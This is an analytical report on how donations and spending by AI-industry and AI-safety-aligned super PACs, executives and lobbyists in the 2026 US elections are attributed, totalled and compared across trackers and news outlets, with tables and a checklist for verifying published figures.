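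Critics think Brockman was buying influence. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, lists the gift among his ties to the Trump administration and accuses him of working with Andreessen and Horowitz to buy influence over technology policy. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* makes the milder point that OpenAI stands to gain from the administration's plans to relax AI rules and regulate at the federal level. Campaign Legal Center argues more generally that the industry's gifts to Trump's causes, starting with his inauguration, brought clear "returns" in influence over policy.

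Brockman and his critics agree that the gift was related to AI, but they disagree about what he wanted from it, which affects how the gift should be classified. For example, OpenAI also sought White House support for its data centres, and a gift made for that purpose would have little to do with whether states may regulate AI models.

### Counting by affiliation

Some compilers avoid judging motive by counting everything that people linked to AI companies give. This can include donations made before the donor had any such link. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and a long-standing Democratic donor, gave $1 million to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris, during the 2024 presidential election. He joined Anthropic's board in late May 2025, at least six months after that election, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings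 appointed to Anthropic board* (2025).

A list compiled without regard to dates would show $1 million from Hastings beside $1 million from Amodei, as if Anthropic's leaders had made two equal gifts for AI safety. Hastings has also served on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, so the same method could equally attribute his donation to either company.

Checking the dates solves only part of the problem. Hastings now supports Gavin Newsom for president. Newsom vetoed one California AI safety bill and signed another, so even a donation to him from a sitting Anthropic director would reveal little about the donor's views on AI rules.

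Relying on a donor's affiliation also causes problems when compilers treat an executive's gift as the company's. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* mentions the Brockmans' gift to Trump's super PAC in an account of what technology companies spend on influence. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, accused OpenAI of lying about its role in creating Leading the Future. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) responds to such criticism by stating that the company has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity.

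Some evidence counts against that account. Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, wrote in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that the "corporate funders all have a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future and OpenAI denied that the company had given any money, and OpenAI said the Brockmans had never donated to the nonprofit. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman's gift to the super PAC, though "corporate funders" doesn't fit that explanation well. Build American AI doesn't publish its donors, so the public can't check.

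This dispute does not affect the comparison between the two sides, because the $25 million to Leading the Future is industry-aligned whether it came from Brockman or his employer. It does affect claims about OpenAI's own election spending, which is zero on the public record. A tally should list the gift under the Brockmans' names and record OpenAI only as the employer.

### Five tests of motive

**The recipient's purpose** should count the most, because anyone can check it and it determines what the money will pay for. It is enough to classify most of the large gifts in this field, but not gifts to parties, general-purpose super PACs or most candidates.

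**The donor's statements** can help with those. A statement made before anyone criticised the gift is better evidence than one made afterwards, and a leaked private message may be better than either. Donors still have reasons to describe their giving in flattering terms.

**A break from past giving** suggests that something changed, but the change may be in the donor's wealth rather than their interest in policy. Amodei's earlier gifts included $5,000 to a Biden fundraising group in 2020, when he worked at OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Both his interest in AI law and his ability to give $1 million have presumably grown since then.

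The timing of a donation is usually weak evidence that it is about AI policy. Congress, the White House or a large state is nearly always considering something about AI, so almost any donation will fall close to a decision. A donation made in the same week as a vote on a particular AI bill would be stronger evidence.

Donations that colleagues make together can reveal a shared purpose, as with the four Anthropic employees whose gifts reached Public First within days of each other before the Bores primary. But colleagues may also give together because one of them is hosting a fundraiser, and the records don't show which reason applies.

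### Two donors

Tom Brown is a useful counterpart to Brockman because he co-founded Anthropic but gave to Republican groups that don't work on AI. Shultz traced his federal giving in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026) and added gifts from state records in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026).

| Test | The Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc. | Brown's $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund |
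|---|---|---|
| Recipient's purpose | Supporting Trump | Supporting Republicans |
| Donor's statements | He gives because the public is turning against AI | In private, he and his wife call themselves allies of the Republican party |
| Past giving | He says he got involved in politics in 2025 | $3,185 in three earlier federal gifts, none to Republicans |
| Timing | Same month as the gift to Leading the Future | During Anthropic's effort to mend relations with the White House |
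| Joint giving | With his wife; other OpenAI executives gave far less | His wife began giving to Republicans in April 2026 |

The strongest evidence on whether the Brockmans' donations were about AI policy is that their gifts to two super PACs match. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting* reports that each spouse gave $12.5 million to each super PAC. According to FEC records and Field's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Donates $25 Million to Pro-Trump Super PAC*, all of these gifts came in September 2025. Identical sums in the same month look like parts of one plan, and one of the super PACs works only on AI.

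The timing of the Brockmans' donation is little evidence that it was about AI policy. Trump issued an order against state AI laws three months later, but his administration already opposed such laws when the Brockmans gave. Donations by Greg Brockman's colleagues at OpenAI don't suggest a company effort either. One of the largest contributions made in 2025 by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was $7,000 to a committee supporting the Democratic senator Mark Warner.

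The Brockmans' AI policy giving therefore comes to between $25 million and $50 million. AI was probably a large part of the motive for the MAGA Inc. gift, so an estimate of how much the couple gave because of AI should be near the top of that range. A total of money given to campaigns over AI rules should include only $25 million, with the higher figure in a note, because MAGA Inc. did not have to spend any of the gift on that subject.

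Brown's range runs from zero to $280,300. The upper figure includes the $250,000 gift to the Senate Leadership Fund, $5,300 for Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, and $25,000 for Project Red TX, a group that recruits Republicans for local races in Texas. The Blackburn gift is the most likely of these to count as safety-aligned, since Public First had endorsed her and several Anthropic employees gave to her in the same week in June. However, Brown's gift arrived on 7 September, a month after Blackburn had won her primary.

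The rest of the money may well have been about AI in a different sense. In late February the Pentagon announced it was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in March. Brown's wife, the entrepreneur Michelle Valentine, started giving to Republicans the next month. Shultz interprets the couple's giving as a conveniently timed rebrand. If so, Brown was trying to help Anthropic with the administration, which isn't the same as supporting AI safety rules. Only the $5,300 has any specific link to the safety-aligned side, so the best estimate of safety-aligned giving is close to zero.

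The disputed half of the Brockmans' giving is almost 90 times the total of Brown's known gifts to Republicans in 2026, so a compiler short of time should investigate the Brockmans first.

### Matching donors to employers

Applying five tests to each of hundreds of small gifts is impractical, so trackers usually group staff donations by employer. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker* puts different versions of a company's name under one label. Some gifts are earmarked, meaning the donor sends them to a campaign through another committee or a fundraising platform. The tracker follows these to the campaign, because otherwise the platform can look like the recipient.

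Company names cause the most obvious errors. A search for exactly "Anthropic" misses a donor who typed "Antropic". A loose search for "Meta" also returns people who work for metal companies. Some entries can't be matched at all. For example, Citation Needed lists $85,000 to Public First from a trader whose other details read "Redacted".

Job titles can mislead too. Jan Leike led an alignment team at Anthropic until May 2026, but the Public First list calls him and several colleagues "Member of Technical Staff". Brown seems to have listed himself as an "engineer" on the Texas gift instead of using his usual, more senior titles. Shultz accepted the match because the middle initial, employer and city all fitted, and he couldn't find another Anthropic employee with that name. He had better evidence for the federal gifts, because the address matched across filings from different years.

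Searching donations by employer usually misses employees' spouses. Valentine doesn't work at Anthropic, so her gifts wouldn't appear in a search for its staff. She made more than half a dozen maximum donations in April, which would total at least $24,500 at $3,500 each. A compiler can report a household total separately, but shouldn't assume that one spouse gave on the other's behalf.

Donations from couples can also be counted twice. Lake (2026), in *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million*, says that each Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., twice the real amount, and that the couple put $50 million into Leading the Future, although they never paid half of that. Those figures add up to $100 million, but the couple gave the two super PACs $50 million in total. Donations from investors and their firms create the same risk. The list of Leading the Future's donors in 金融界 includes $50 million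 from Andreessen Horowitz and another $25 million from its two founders, although the firm's figure already includes the founders' money. The listed donations add up to $100.1 million, but the stated total is nearly $76 million.

When donors change jobs, their donations can be listed under the wrong company. Transformer found $17,500 in donations listed under OpenAI from someone who had left for Anthropic in 2024. That is almost 6 percent of the roughly $300,000 that OpenAI employees gave directly to campaigns. The compiler should use the donor's employer on the date of each donation, not the one on their current online profile.

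The FEC's data also leaves out people whose gifts don't add up to $200. This matters little for Anthropic, where the median donor gave campaigns $6,500 in total. Even if another 500 employees had each given $150, they would have added only $75,000 to the $880,000. The gap would matter more for a company whose staff mostly give small amounts. The data also leaves out all gifts to state candidates, so Shultz had to search state databases for Brown.

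Even a correct match doesn't show which side a donation supports. According to Transformer, many of the largest donors at OpenAI seem to work on AI safety. Stan reported that in July some OpenAI employees promised Guardrails Alliance a combined total of over $200,000, although the company's president had helped fund the group's rival.

### Employee gifts to Public First in one quarter

Axios reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the Public First super PAC in the second quarter of 2026. That figure seems to leave out Amodei, whose gift Axios lists separately.

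| Donors, April to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | $1,000,000 |
| Five other Anthropic employees | $2,154,900 |
| A Google DeepMind employee | $250,000 |
| OpenAI | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,409,900** |

The total is $2.41 million without Amodei, which fits Axios's "more than $2 million". Including him brings it to roughly the $3.4 million that the super PAC raised that quarter, so people at these three companies supplied nearly all of it.

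The smallest entry, $5,000, shows how easily an employee's gift can be mistaken for a company's. The Washington Examiner attributes it to "Anthropic rival OpenAI". But OpenAI said on 1 June that it had never given to a super PAC, and Axios counts only donations from employees, so the donor was almost certainly an OpenAI employee.

The phrase "employees of three companies" also suggests a broader movement than the records show. If the OpenAI gift came from one person, Amodei and seven others gave all of the money. Direct gifts to campaigns are better evidence of wide support among staff. Anthropic staff gave $880,000, which works out to roughly 70 donors at Transformer's average of about $12,500 each, although the three largest donors gave almost a third of the total.

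## How trackers and journalists build their totals

Nearly every published figure for AI election money starts from the same FEC filings, but compilers update at different times and add different information from other sources.

### The trackers

Molly White's Tech Influence Watch covers the most money and has the most detailed published method. It grew out of Follow the Crypto, a site White had run since 2024. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, White explains that she expanded the site because some of the same operatives and investors were behind both the crypto and AI super PACs.

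The site covers companies for which crypto or AI is a meaningful part of the business, along with their executives and major investors. Under the rule in White's *Colophon*, the site attributes a gift to a company if the company made it or the donor listed the company as their employer. The launch post could therefore attribute $37.6 million in contributions to OpenAI, even though the company says it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. The site leaves out state races and doesn't try to track dark money. But the launch post also attributes $20 million to Anthropic, which matches the company's first gift to Public First Action, so White seems to have added at least one announced nonprofit gift by hand.

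The site also publishes several large totals that are easy to confuse. Citation Needed's *Money flow* reports that crypto and AI donors had put $387.1 million into the 2026 cycle, of which $215.8 million went to the super PACs White tracks. Those super PACs had spent only $91.6 million for or against candidates. The $340 million total in *Crypto and AI PACs* includes $70.5 million left over from the previous cycle. White writes in the launch post that the two industries "spent more than $400 million" to buy Congress, but that figure counts contributions, and much of the money was still in super PAC accounts.

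Transformer's tracker covers a chosen list of AI committees, plus donations by AI company staff. Transformer splits the running total into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" money. Around 10 April the total was $11.71 million. By late June other compilers had totals about four times as high, so anyone citing a live tracker should give the date they viewed it.

AI Money Watch follows only Leading the Future. Demand Progress' *AI Money Watch Tracks Big Tech Super PAC Leading the Future's Efforts* describes the super PAC's aim as killing AI safeguards, so the narrow scope was deliberate. Common Dreams reported that the site launched with 21 races and 13 endorsed candidates, and showed $5.7 million in ads against Alex Bores. The site may well be accurate about Leading the Future, but it does not show that Public First's network was spending millions to support Bores.

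The Tech Oversight Project lists 17 committees. It draws on IRS and other public records as well as the FEC's, so it can include state-level groups that the federal trackers miss. In *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), the group accuses technology executives of pushing a "dangerous agenda". It also runs a library of the committees' ads, which it acknowledges can't include every digital ad (Tech Oversight Project, 2026).

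OpenSecrets, a nonprofit, tracks campaign money from every industry. Many readers saw its AI figures in an NPR story that local stations republished.

| Tracker | Scope | Sources | Updates | Who pays, and stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Influence Watch | Crypto and AI, federal | Mostly FEC | As filings arrive | Readers; critical of both AI networks |
| Transformer's tracker | AI committees and company staff, federal | FEC | Every six hours | A publication about AI; sorts money by side |
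| AI Money Watch | Leading the Future only | FEC | With new filings | A progressive advocacy group; opposes the network |
| Tech Oversight Project | 17 committees | FEC, IRS and others | Dated by hand | An advocacy group; opposes large technology companies |
| OpenSecrets | All federal campaign money | FEC | With new filings | A nonprofit; no AI campaign of its own |

Smaller trackers often borrow from larger ones. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* introduces AI Vote Guide, whose sources include Transformer, OpenSecrets and news reports, so a match with Transformer's figures isn't independent confirmation. AI Vote Guide's headline figure is roughly $185 million "put into" the midterms. Leading the Future's launch figure of $100 million, Meta's $65 million and Anthropic's first $20 million add up to exactly $185 million. If the total was built that way, it mixes pledges,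 state money and a gift that Anthropic had barred from election use.

### Analyses with narrower rules

Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) counts only gifts of $5,000 or more from for-profit companies to super PACs and similar committees, through March 2026. It found that technology and AI companies had given $60 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million of that to Leading the Future, so treating that money as the firm's founders' own would cut the corporate total to about $10 million.

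The rule also leaves out the Brockmans, who gave as individuals, and Anthropic, which gave to a nonprofit. Public Citizen mentions Anthropic's gift and Meta's $65 million as examples of what the count misses. Its figure is useful for studying corporate donations, but it can't show how much money either side had.

Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, added up spending by eight large crypto and AI committees. *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* (Duong, 2026) reports that they had spent over $100 million by 28 July. Only $25.7 million of that was AI money, all from Leading the Future's affiliates, because the analysis omits Public First and Meta's groups.

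Duong lists transfers separately from money raised, which prevents the most common double count. In the text, the fundraising figures run to 30 June, but a note under the table gives the end date as 31 March. The March date must be right for the transfers, because the table shows $10 million going to each of Leading the Future's affiliates, and each had received $20 million by the end of June.

News organisations have their own interests in this subject. Bond and McDaniel disclose that Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR, and Bot Mutiny notes that The Intercept sued OpenAI in 2024 over its use of copyrighted articles. Neither fact shows that a figure is wrong, and both newsrooms worked from public filings that anyone can check.

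### The summer 2026 figures

| Compiler | Date | Spent | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project | 12 June | Over $54 million | 17 committees, federal and other records |
| OpenSecrets | 22 June | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, congressional races |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | 22 June | $47.1 million | The two networks, plus Meta's groups in Texas and Illinois |
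| Fortune | 26 June | Over $50 million | AI-related super PACs |
| CNBC | 30 June | At least $44 million | The two networks, House and Senate |
| Tech Influence Watch | Early July | $45.5 million | The two networks, federal |
| Business Insider | 26 July | Over $65 million | Unclear |

The figures from OpenSecrets, CNBC and Tech Influence Watch are consistent. According to Michigan Public, OpenSecrets attributed $23.5 million to Leading the Future and $16.6 million to Public First, leaving $3.2 million for other groups. The two networks' combined total of $40.1 million is therefore the figure to compare with the other two sources. In early July, Citation Needed's *Networks* put the two networks at $24.7 million and $20.8 million. Most of the increase came from Public First, which fits its heavy spending on Bores just before the 23 June primary.

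Part of that increase probably happened before OpenSecrets published its figure. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put Public First's total at $18.9 million on the same day, which was $2.3 million higher. Its log shows about $2.5 million in new ads for Bores since 19 June, so OpenSecrets' figure was probably about three days behind.

The same tracker's $26.3 million for Leading the Future is harder to explain, because it is higher than Tech Influence Watch's figure from early July and even Duong's from 28 July. The tracker may have counted some ads twice, but its log doesn't show which. The log does show that in March, Jobs and Democracy PAC amended about $1 million of reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, to zero. A tracker that kept the first version would wrongly show Public First attacking a Democrat. Citation Needed lists no such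 spending.

The Tech Oversight Project's figure is the earliest in the table, yet it is higher than all but one of the later ones. Because the dates differ, the table understates the gap. The two networks' spending on Bores rose by about $8 million between 12 and 22 June, so the tracker that reached $47.1 million on 22 June can have counted at most about $39 million on 12 June, at least $15 million less than the Tech Oversight Project.

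State money is the most likely reason. By August the group had found more than $20 million in AI money in state-level races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. But outside California, Meta's committees had visibly spent very little by June. State money may therefore be the reason only if the group counted gifts to committees as spending.

Fortune published its $27 million figure three days after the New York primary, when the records included the last ads for Bores. Bond and McDaniel later put You Can Push Back's spending on him at $3.3 million, well above the nearly $2 million reported before the vote. With that correction and Transformer's higher count for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the five main committees in the race spent about $27.4 million, which accounts for Fortune's figure.

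Business Insider's figure of more than $65 million is higher than the $55.5 million that Tech Influence Watch reported three weeks later for AI committees' spending in federal races. Business Insider may have included state spending or counted more committees, but the other published totals don't show which.

The fundraising totals are much further apart. The Tech Oversight Project's total of $237 million is almost three times the $85 million that Citation Needed reported for the two networks' super PACs. Adding $65 million from Meta and $10 million for California Leads brings the lower figure to $160 million, which leaves $77 million unexplained. Most of that is probably money that was announced but not reported as received. Leading the Future's announced $140 million, Anthropic's first gift and the same $75 million in state money add up to $235 million.

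Some news stories also kept old figures after being updated. On 14 July, NPR raised its figure for the Bores race in New York's 12th District from over $15 million to over $29 million, but left OpenSecrets' national total at $43.3 million. That leaves about $14 million for all other races combined, yet Leading the Future alone had spent more than that outside the district. KERA News (2026) still carried the $43.3 million total in a version marked as updated on 24 August, two months after the count.

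### The final $79 million

Two days after the election, Stan cited a final figure of $79 million from Tech Influence Watch for AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. The figure covers both primaries and the general election. About a third of the money went to New York's 12th District, and the other 67 seats averaged roughly $800,000 each.

Stan attributes the money to two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Even by early December, they had spent between $61.6 million and $63.5 million, so at least $15 million must have come from other committees. You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance had spent about $4.2 million on Bores, and Guardrails Alliance later set aside $1.2 million for three other races. That leaves roughly $10 million, some of which may be general-election spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

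Gage's total of $72.3 million, dated one day later, is almost $7 million lower. The most likely reason is that it covers a different list of committees, since another day of filings would normally raise a total.

The $79 million excludes state races, which account for nearly all of Meta's political money. It also excludes nonprofits' issue ads, lobbying, direct gifts to candidates, and money the super PACs raised but didn't spend on ads.

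A post-election total may also include crypto spending. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' super PAC spending at $250 million. If the AI part is the same $79 million, it makes up less than a third of that total.

### The Intercept's 5 percent

Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. He took the spending from FEC records up to 26 October and used ratings from FiftyPlusOne, an election analytics site, to judge which races were contested.

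The calculation can be reconstructed from the published figures. *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election, for a total of $59.2 million. Five percent of that is about $3 million. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, 31 percent of it ($2.3 million) in competitive races. That would leave about $0.7 million from Public First.

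All of Leading the Future's $2.3 million went to Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, because that was the only competitive contest it had entered. The result therefore depends heavily on how FiftyPlusOne rated that race, and also on what the money is divided by.

| Calculation | Share spent on contested general election races |
|---|---|
| As published | 5% |
| With South Carolina rated safe | About 1% |
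| Leaving out the $21.3 million spent on Bores | About 8% |
| As a share of general election spending only | About a third |
| With later spending on Graham, by early December | At least 8% |

The last row reflects $5.2 million for Graham, more than twice the $2.3 million in Sledge's analysis. Building the Future's $2.51 million accounts for most of the difference. Adding it to the $2.3 million gives the $4.8 million that Stan reported after the election, and adding it to the $7.4 million gives the roughly $10 million in general election spending that WIRED reported. Either Sledge's list of committees didn't include Building the Future, or the group reported its ads after 26 October.

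The 5 percent figure is a fair measure of how little the networks had spent by late October on races that could decide control of Congress. But Sledge reports that most of their primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt. In a district that one party is sure to win, such as New York's 12th, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat.

Sledge and the observers he interviewed attribute the low share to public hostility towards AI. Duong describes another possible reason: Leading the Future copied crypto's Fairshake network, which often spent on candidates who were already ahead in the primary of the party likely to win. But Fairshake also spent heavily in contested general elections in 2024, so its example can't fully explain why the AI networks spent so little on them.

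### Checking a published total

1. **Find out what happened to the money.** Donors may only have pledged it, or the group may not have spent it yet.
2. **Look for the date of the data.** The date on an article may be weeks later, and an update may have changed only some of the numbers.
3. **Get the list of committees.** Late arrivals and single-race groups are easy to miss.
4. **See which industries and elections it covers.** Look for crypto money and state races in particular.
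5. **Check whose name is on each gift.** A company's total may consist of its executives' personal gifts.
6. **Add up the parts.** If they fall short of the total, ask who supplied the rest. If they exceed it, look for transfers or repeated filings.
7. **Trace the figure to whoever counted it.** Five articles citing one tracker are one piece of evidence.
8. **For a percentage, find both numbers behind it.** If it depends on outside ratings, see how much changes when one large race moves to another category.
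9. **Note who published it and what they left out.** An advocacy group can report one network accurately and still give a misleading picture of the whole field.

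## Testing claims about who outspends whom

Each side says the other is better funded. When Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action in February 2026, it wrote that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to stronger AI rules, according to Bond and McDaniel. Alex Bores said on the night he lost that "a handful of oligarchs" had spent over $10 million to make an example of his race. On the other side, David Sacks complained of a $1 billion campaign to spread fear of AI, and Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said his opponents spent a decade building a network of policy groups. In July, Axios judged that AI safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising".

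The answer depends heavily on what is being compared. The receipts and spending below come from Citation Needed in early July.

| Mid-2026 | Industry-aligned | Safety-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported super PAC receipts | $75.8 million | $9.2 million | 8.2 to 1 |
| Announced totals | $140 million (April) | $80 million (June) | 1.75 to 1 |
| Independent expenditures | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | 1.2 to 1 |
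| The Bores race, two networks only | $8.2 million | $13.2 million to $15 million | 1 to 1.6, or 1 to 1.8 |

### Why 8 to 1 is too high

Public First's super PACs can't have spent $20.8 million on ads with $9.2 million in receipts unless they owed vendors for more than half of the ad spending. Reporting lag explains only part of the mismatch. On 22 October, Citation Needed still showed $12.9 million in receipts for the network and $23.3 million in spending. It listed about $8.5 million from the nonprofit Public First Action, but the committees' own filings show $24.3 million from that source.

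A better mid-year estimate of the network's receipts adds its ad spending to the cash it had left. Axios reported that the network's three super PACs had about $494,000, $1.3 million and $315,000 in the bank at the end of June, or $2.1 million in all. If they had no large debts, they must have taken in at least $22.9 million from outside the network to cover both the ads and that balance. Transfers between them don't affect this sum, because each dollar is either spent once or still in one of the accounts. The industry-aligned side therefore took in at most about 3.3 times as much.

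That is still a large lead, but anyone who quotes 8 to 1 is mostly measuring a gap in a database.

### The same ratios at the end of the cycle

Transformer reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC had received $20.74 million by 30 September, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists $8.41 million in receipts for that committee. The Public First super PAC received $4.91 million and passed $4.35 million to the other two. Counting that transfer only once, the three PACs received $29.7 million from outside the group.

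The total for Leading the Future's network stayed at $75.9 million. Think Big's receipts had grown to $25.03 million by mid-October, but Transformer shows that all of this came from Leading the Future, apart from Ron Conway's $500,000 and a difference within rounding. The post-general reports may show additional late donors on either side.

| End of cycle | Industry-aligned | Safety-aligned | Ratio |
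|---|---|---|---|
| Super PAC receipts from outside each network | $75.9 million | $29.7 million | 2.6 to 1 |
| Announced totals | $140 million | $100 million | 1.4 to 1 |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | $24.5 million to $26.4 million | 1.4 to 1, or 1.5 to 1 |
| Independent expenditures outside the Bores race | $29.4 million | $11.3 million | 2.6 to 1 |

The $100 million is Public First Action's June total plus Anthropic's second gift. Leading the Future's $140 million dates from April and may include $25 million that the Brockmans pledged but never gave. Without that pledge, the announced totals would be nearly level, at 1.15 to 1.

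The range for safety-aligned ads comes from the disputed count of Jobs and Democracy PAC's spending on Bores. Excluding his race removes the dispute and reveals a larger gap, with the industry-aligned network outspending its rival by 2.6 to 1 in all other races. After early July, the network bought about $12.9 million in ads to Public First's $3.7 million, or 3.5 to 1, so a ratio calculated just after the New York primary measured the two sides' spending when it was closest.

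Including groups outside the two networks shifts the comparison toward the safety-aligned side. In the Bores race, counting spending by You Can Push Back, Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance brings support for him to between $17.4 million and $19.2 million, more than twice what Think Big spent against him. Nationally, adding the three groups' spending on Bores reduces the industry-aligned lead to about 1.2 to 1 if the higher Bores figure is used.

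The safety-aligned side may have spent more in total. Stan reported $79 million in spending by AI super PACs. Subtracting Leading the Future's $37.6 million leaves $41.4 million, so the safety-aligned side would be slightly ahead if it spent all of the remainder. The $41.4 million is an upper limit because the committees behind about $10 million of it are unidentified.

Including crypto money can make the ratio much more lopsided. White puts combined spending by crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million, of which $170 million was crypto. Comparing the full $250 million with Public First's $26.4 million would give a ratio of more than 9 to 1, but it would count Public First's own ads as opposition spending and include a great deal of money spent to influence crypto regulation.

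### Lobbying

Which side spends more on lobbying depends on which companies are counted. Anthropic reported $3.53 million in federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, so the safety-aligned side leads by 1.6 to 1 if only those two are counted. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) puts Meta at $5.99 million in the second quarter alone, three times Anthropic's $1.97 million. Amazon reported $4.36 million, Google $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million.

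The table compares Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying with OpenAI's plus various shares of those four companies' combined $16.6 million.

| Share of the four companies' lobbying counted | Industry-aligned total | Ratio to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | 1 to 1.6 |
| 10 percent | $2.9 million | 1.5 to 1 |
| 25 percent | $5.4 million | 2.7 to 1 |
| All | $17.8 million | 9 to 1 |

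The two sides' spending is equal if the four companies spend just under 5 percent of their lobbying money on AI, or about 13 percent if only Meta is included. It seems very likely that these companies spend more than 5 percent on AI, but some of that lobbying may have had nothing to do with state laws or safety rules.

The comparison also counts all of Anthropic's lobbying as support for safety rules, which may overstate spending on that side. If only half of the lobbying supported such rules, every ratio in the table would shift by a factor of two towards the industry-aligned side. On the other hand, the table leaves out the safety nonprofits' own lobbyists.

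OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together still outspend Anthropic on lobbying, but by a smaller ratio than in 2025. According to Issue One's count, which Bond and McDaniel cite, the four companies spent a combined $50.9 million that year, 16 times Anthropic's $3.1 million. In the second quarter of 2026 they outspent Anthropic by about 6 to 1 counting only Google's own report, or 7 to 1 with the rest of Alphabet included. These are whole-company totals, so they exaggerate the gap in AI lobbying in both years and are better evidence that the gap shrank than of how large it is.

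The Next Web's headline is accurate for the two companies combined and for Anthropic alone, but OpenAI still spent about $50,000 less than Nvidia. The combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI can show that AI developers are lobbying more, but it can't show which side spends more, because the two companies are usually on different sides.

### Moving Anthropic, and adding Meta or philanthropy

Readers who think Anthropic belongs with the rest of the industry can move its money to the industry side and see how the ratios change. The first row repeats the end-of-cycle ratios, using the higher count for Public First's ads.

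| Change to the end-of-cycle figures | Super PAC receipts | Announced totals | Election ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Move Anthropic to the industry side | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 | No change |
| Add Meta's $65 million | 4.7 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Add the high estimate for Jaan Tallinn's 2025 grants | No change | 1.2 to 1 | No change |
| Add the $1 billion philanthropy figure | No change | 1 to 8 | No change |

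Moving Anthropic from one side to the other changes announced totals the most, because it shifts $40 million. It shifts only about $3.4 million in receipts, all of it gifts from the company's employees. The election-ad ratio stays the same because Anthropic barred the use of its gifts in elections and the table sorts ads by the committee that bought them.

A critic could also move the $24.3 million that Public First Action sent to its super PACs out of the safety-aligned total, arguing that Anthropic's gifts freed up that money. That would leave only about $2 million in safety-aligned receipts and push the ratio above 50 to 1, but the critic would have to assume that every dollar of the transfers depended on Anthropic.

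Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total covers donors on both sides, so it can't show which side spends more.

Unlike Anthropic's gifts, Meta's $65 million nearly doubles the industry-aligned lead in receipts but barely affects the spending ratio. Meta's groups had spent only $1.9 million up to June, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, though later state filings could raise that figure. Because the $65 million went to state-level committees, the 4.7 to 1 ratio combines federal and state money.

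Only adding philanthropy can put the safety-aligned side far ahead, and the result depends almost entirely on which grants count. Tallinn's 2025 grants add at most $13.8 million. Adding Sacks's $1 billion figure would put the safety-aligned side ahead by about 8 to 1, but that figure covers many years and includes technical research. If 5 to 40 percent of it was political, the same range as for Tallinn's grants, the result would range from near parity to a safety-aligned lead of 3.6 to 1.

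Even that range is unfair to the safety-aligned side, because it includes years of that side's research and education money but none of the industry's. It may also count some money twice, since Public First Action's unnamed donors could include the same philanthropists.

### Axios on fundraising

Axios concluded that safety groups were "far behind industry fundraising" in its coverage of filings that ran to 30 June. Axios sorts groups by network and adds Guardrails Alliance to the safety-aligned side.

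The article's main industry figure is the $31.5 million Leading the Future had in the bank after sending $20 million to its affiliates. The comparable figure for the other side is about $2.5 million, which combines the balances of Public First's three super PACs with nearly $400,000 at Guardrails Alliance. The industry's lead is more than 12 to 1, even without the money Think Big and American Mission still held. But Public First's committees had just emptied their accounts on the Bores race, so their balances would have been low however much they had raised.

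The order reverses for money raised during the quarter. The Public First super PAC raised about $3.4 million and Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit, for a total of about $13 million. Leading the Future's network raised little or nothing from new donors in those three months.

Over the whole cycle to that point, the industry-aligned super PACs had received about three times as much as the safety-aligned side. Their lead in announced totals was smaller, at 1.75 to 1, and the safety-aligned side was catching up, since Public First Action had reported its $80 million total two weeks earlier.

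Only one measure, the super PACs' accumulated money, supports the claim. The claim would have been correct if it had said "far behind in super PAC money so far this cycle."

### American Promise on the two networks

American Promise (2026), which campaigns to limit money in politics, wrote in a July roundup that Leading the Future "has raised $75 million" while Public First Action "claims that it has raised $80 million". A reader would conclude that the safety-aligned side had moved slightly ahead in fundraising.

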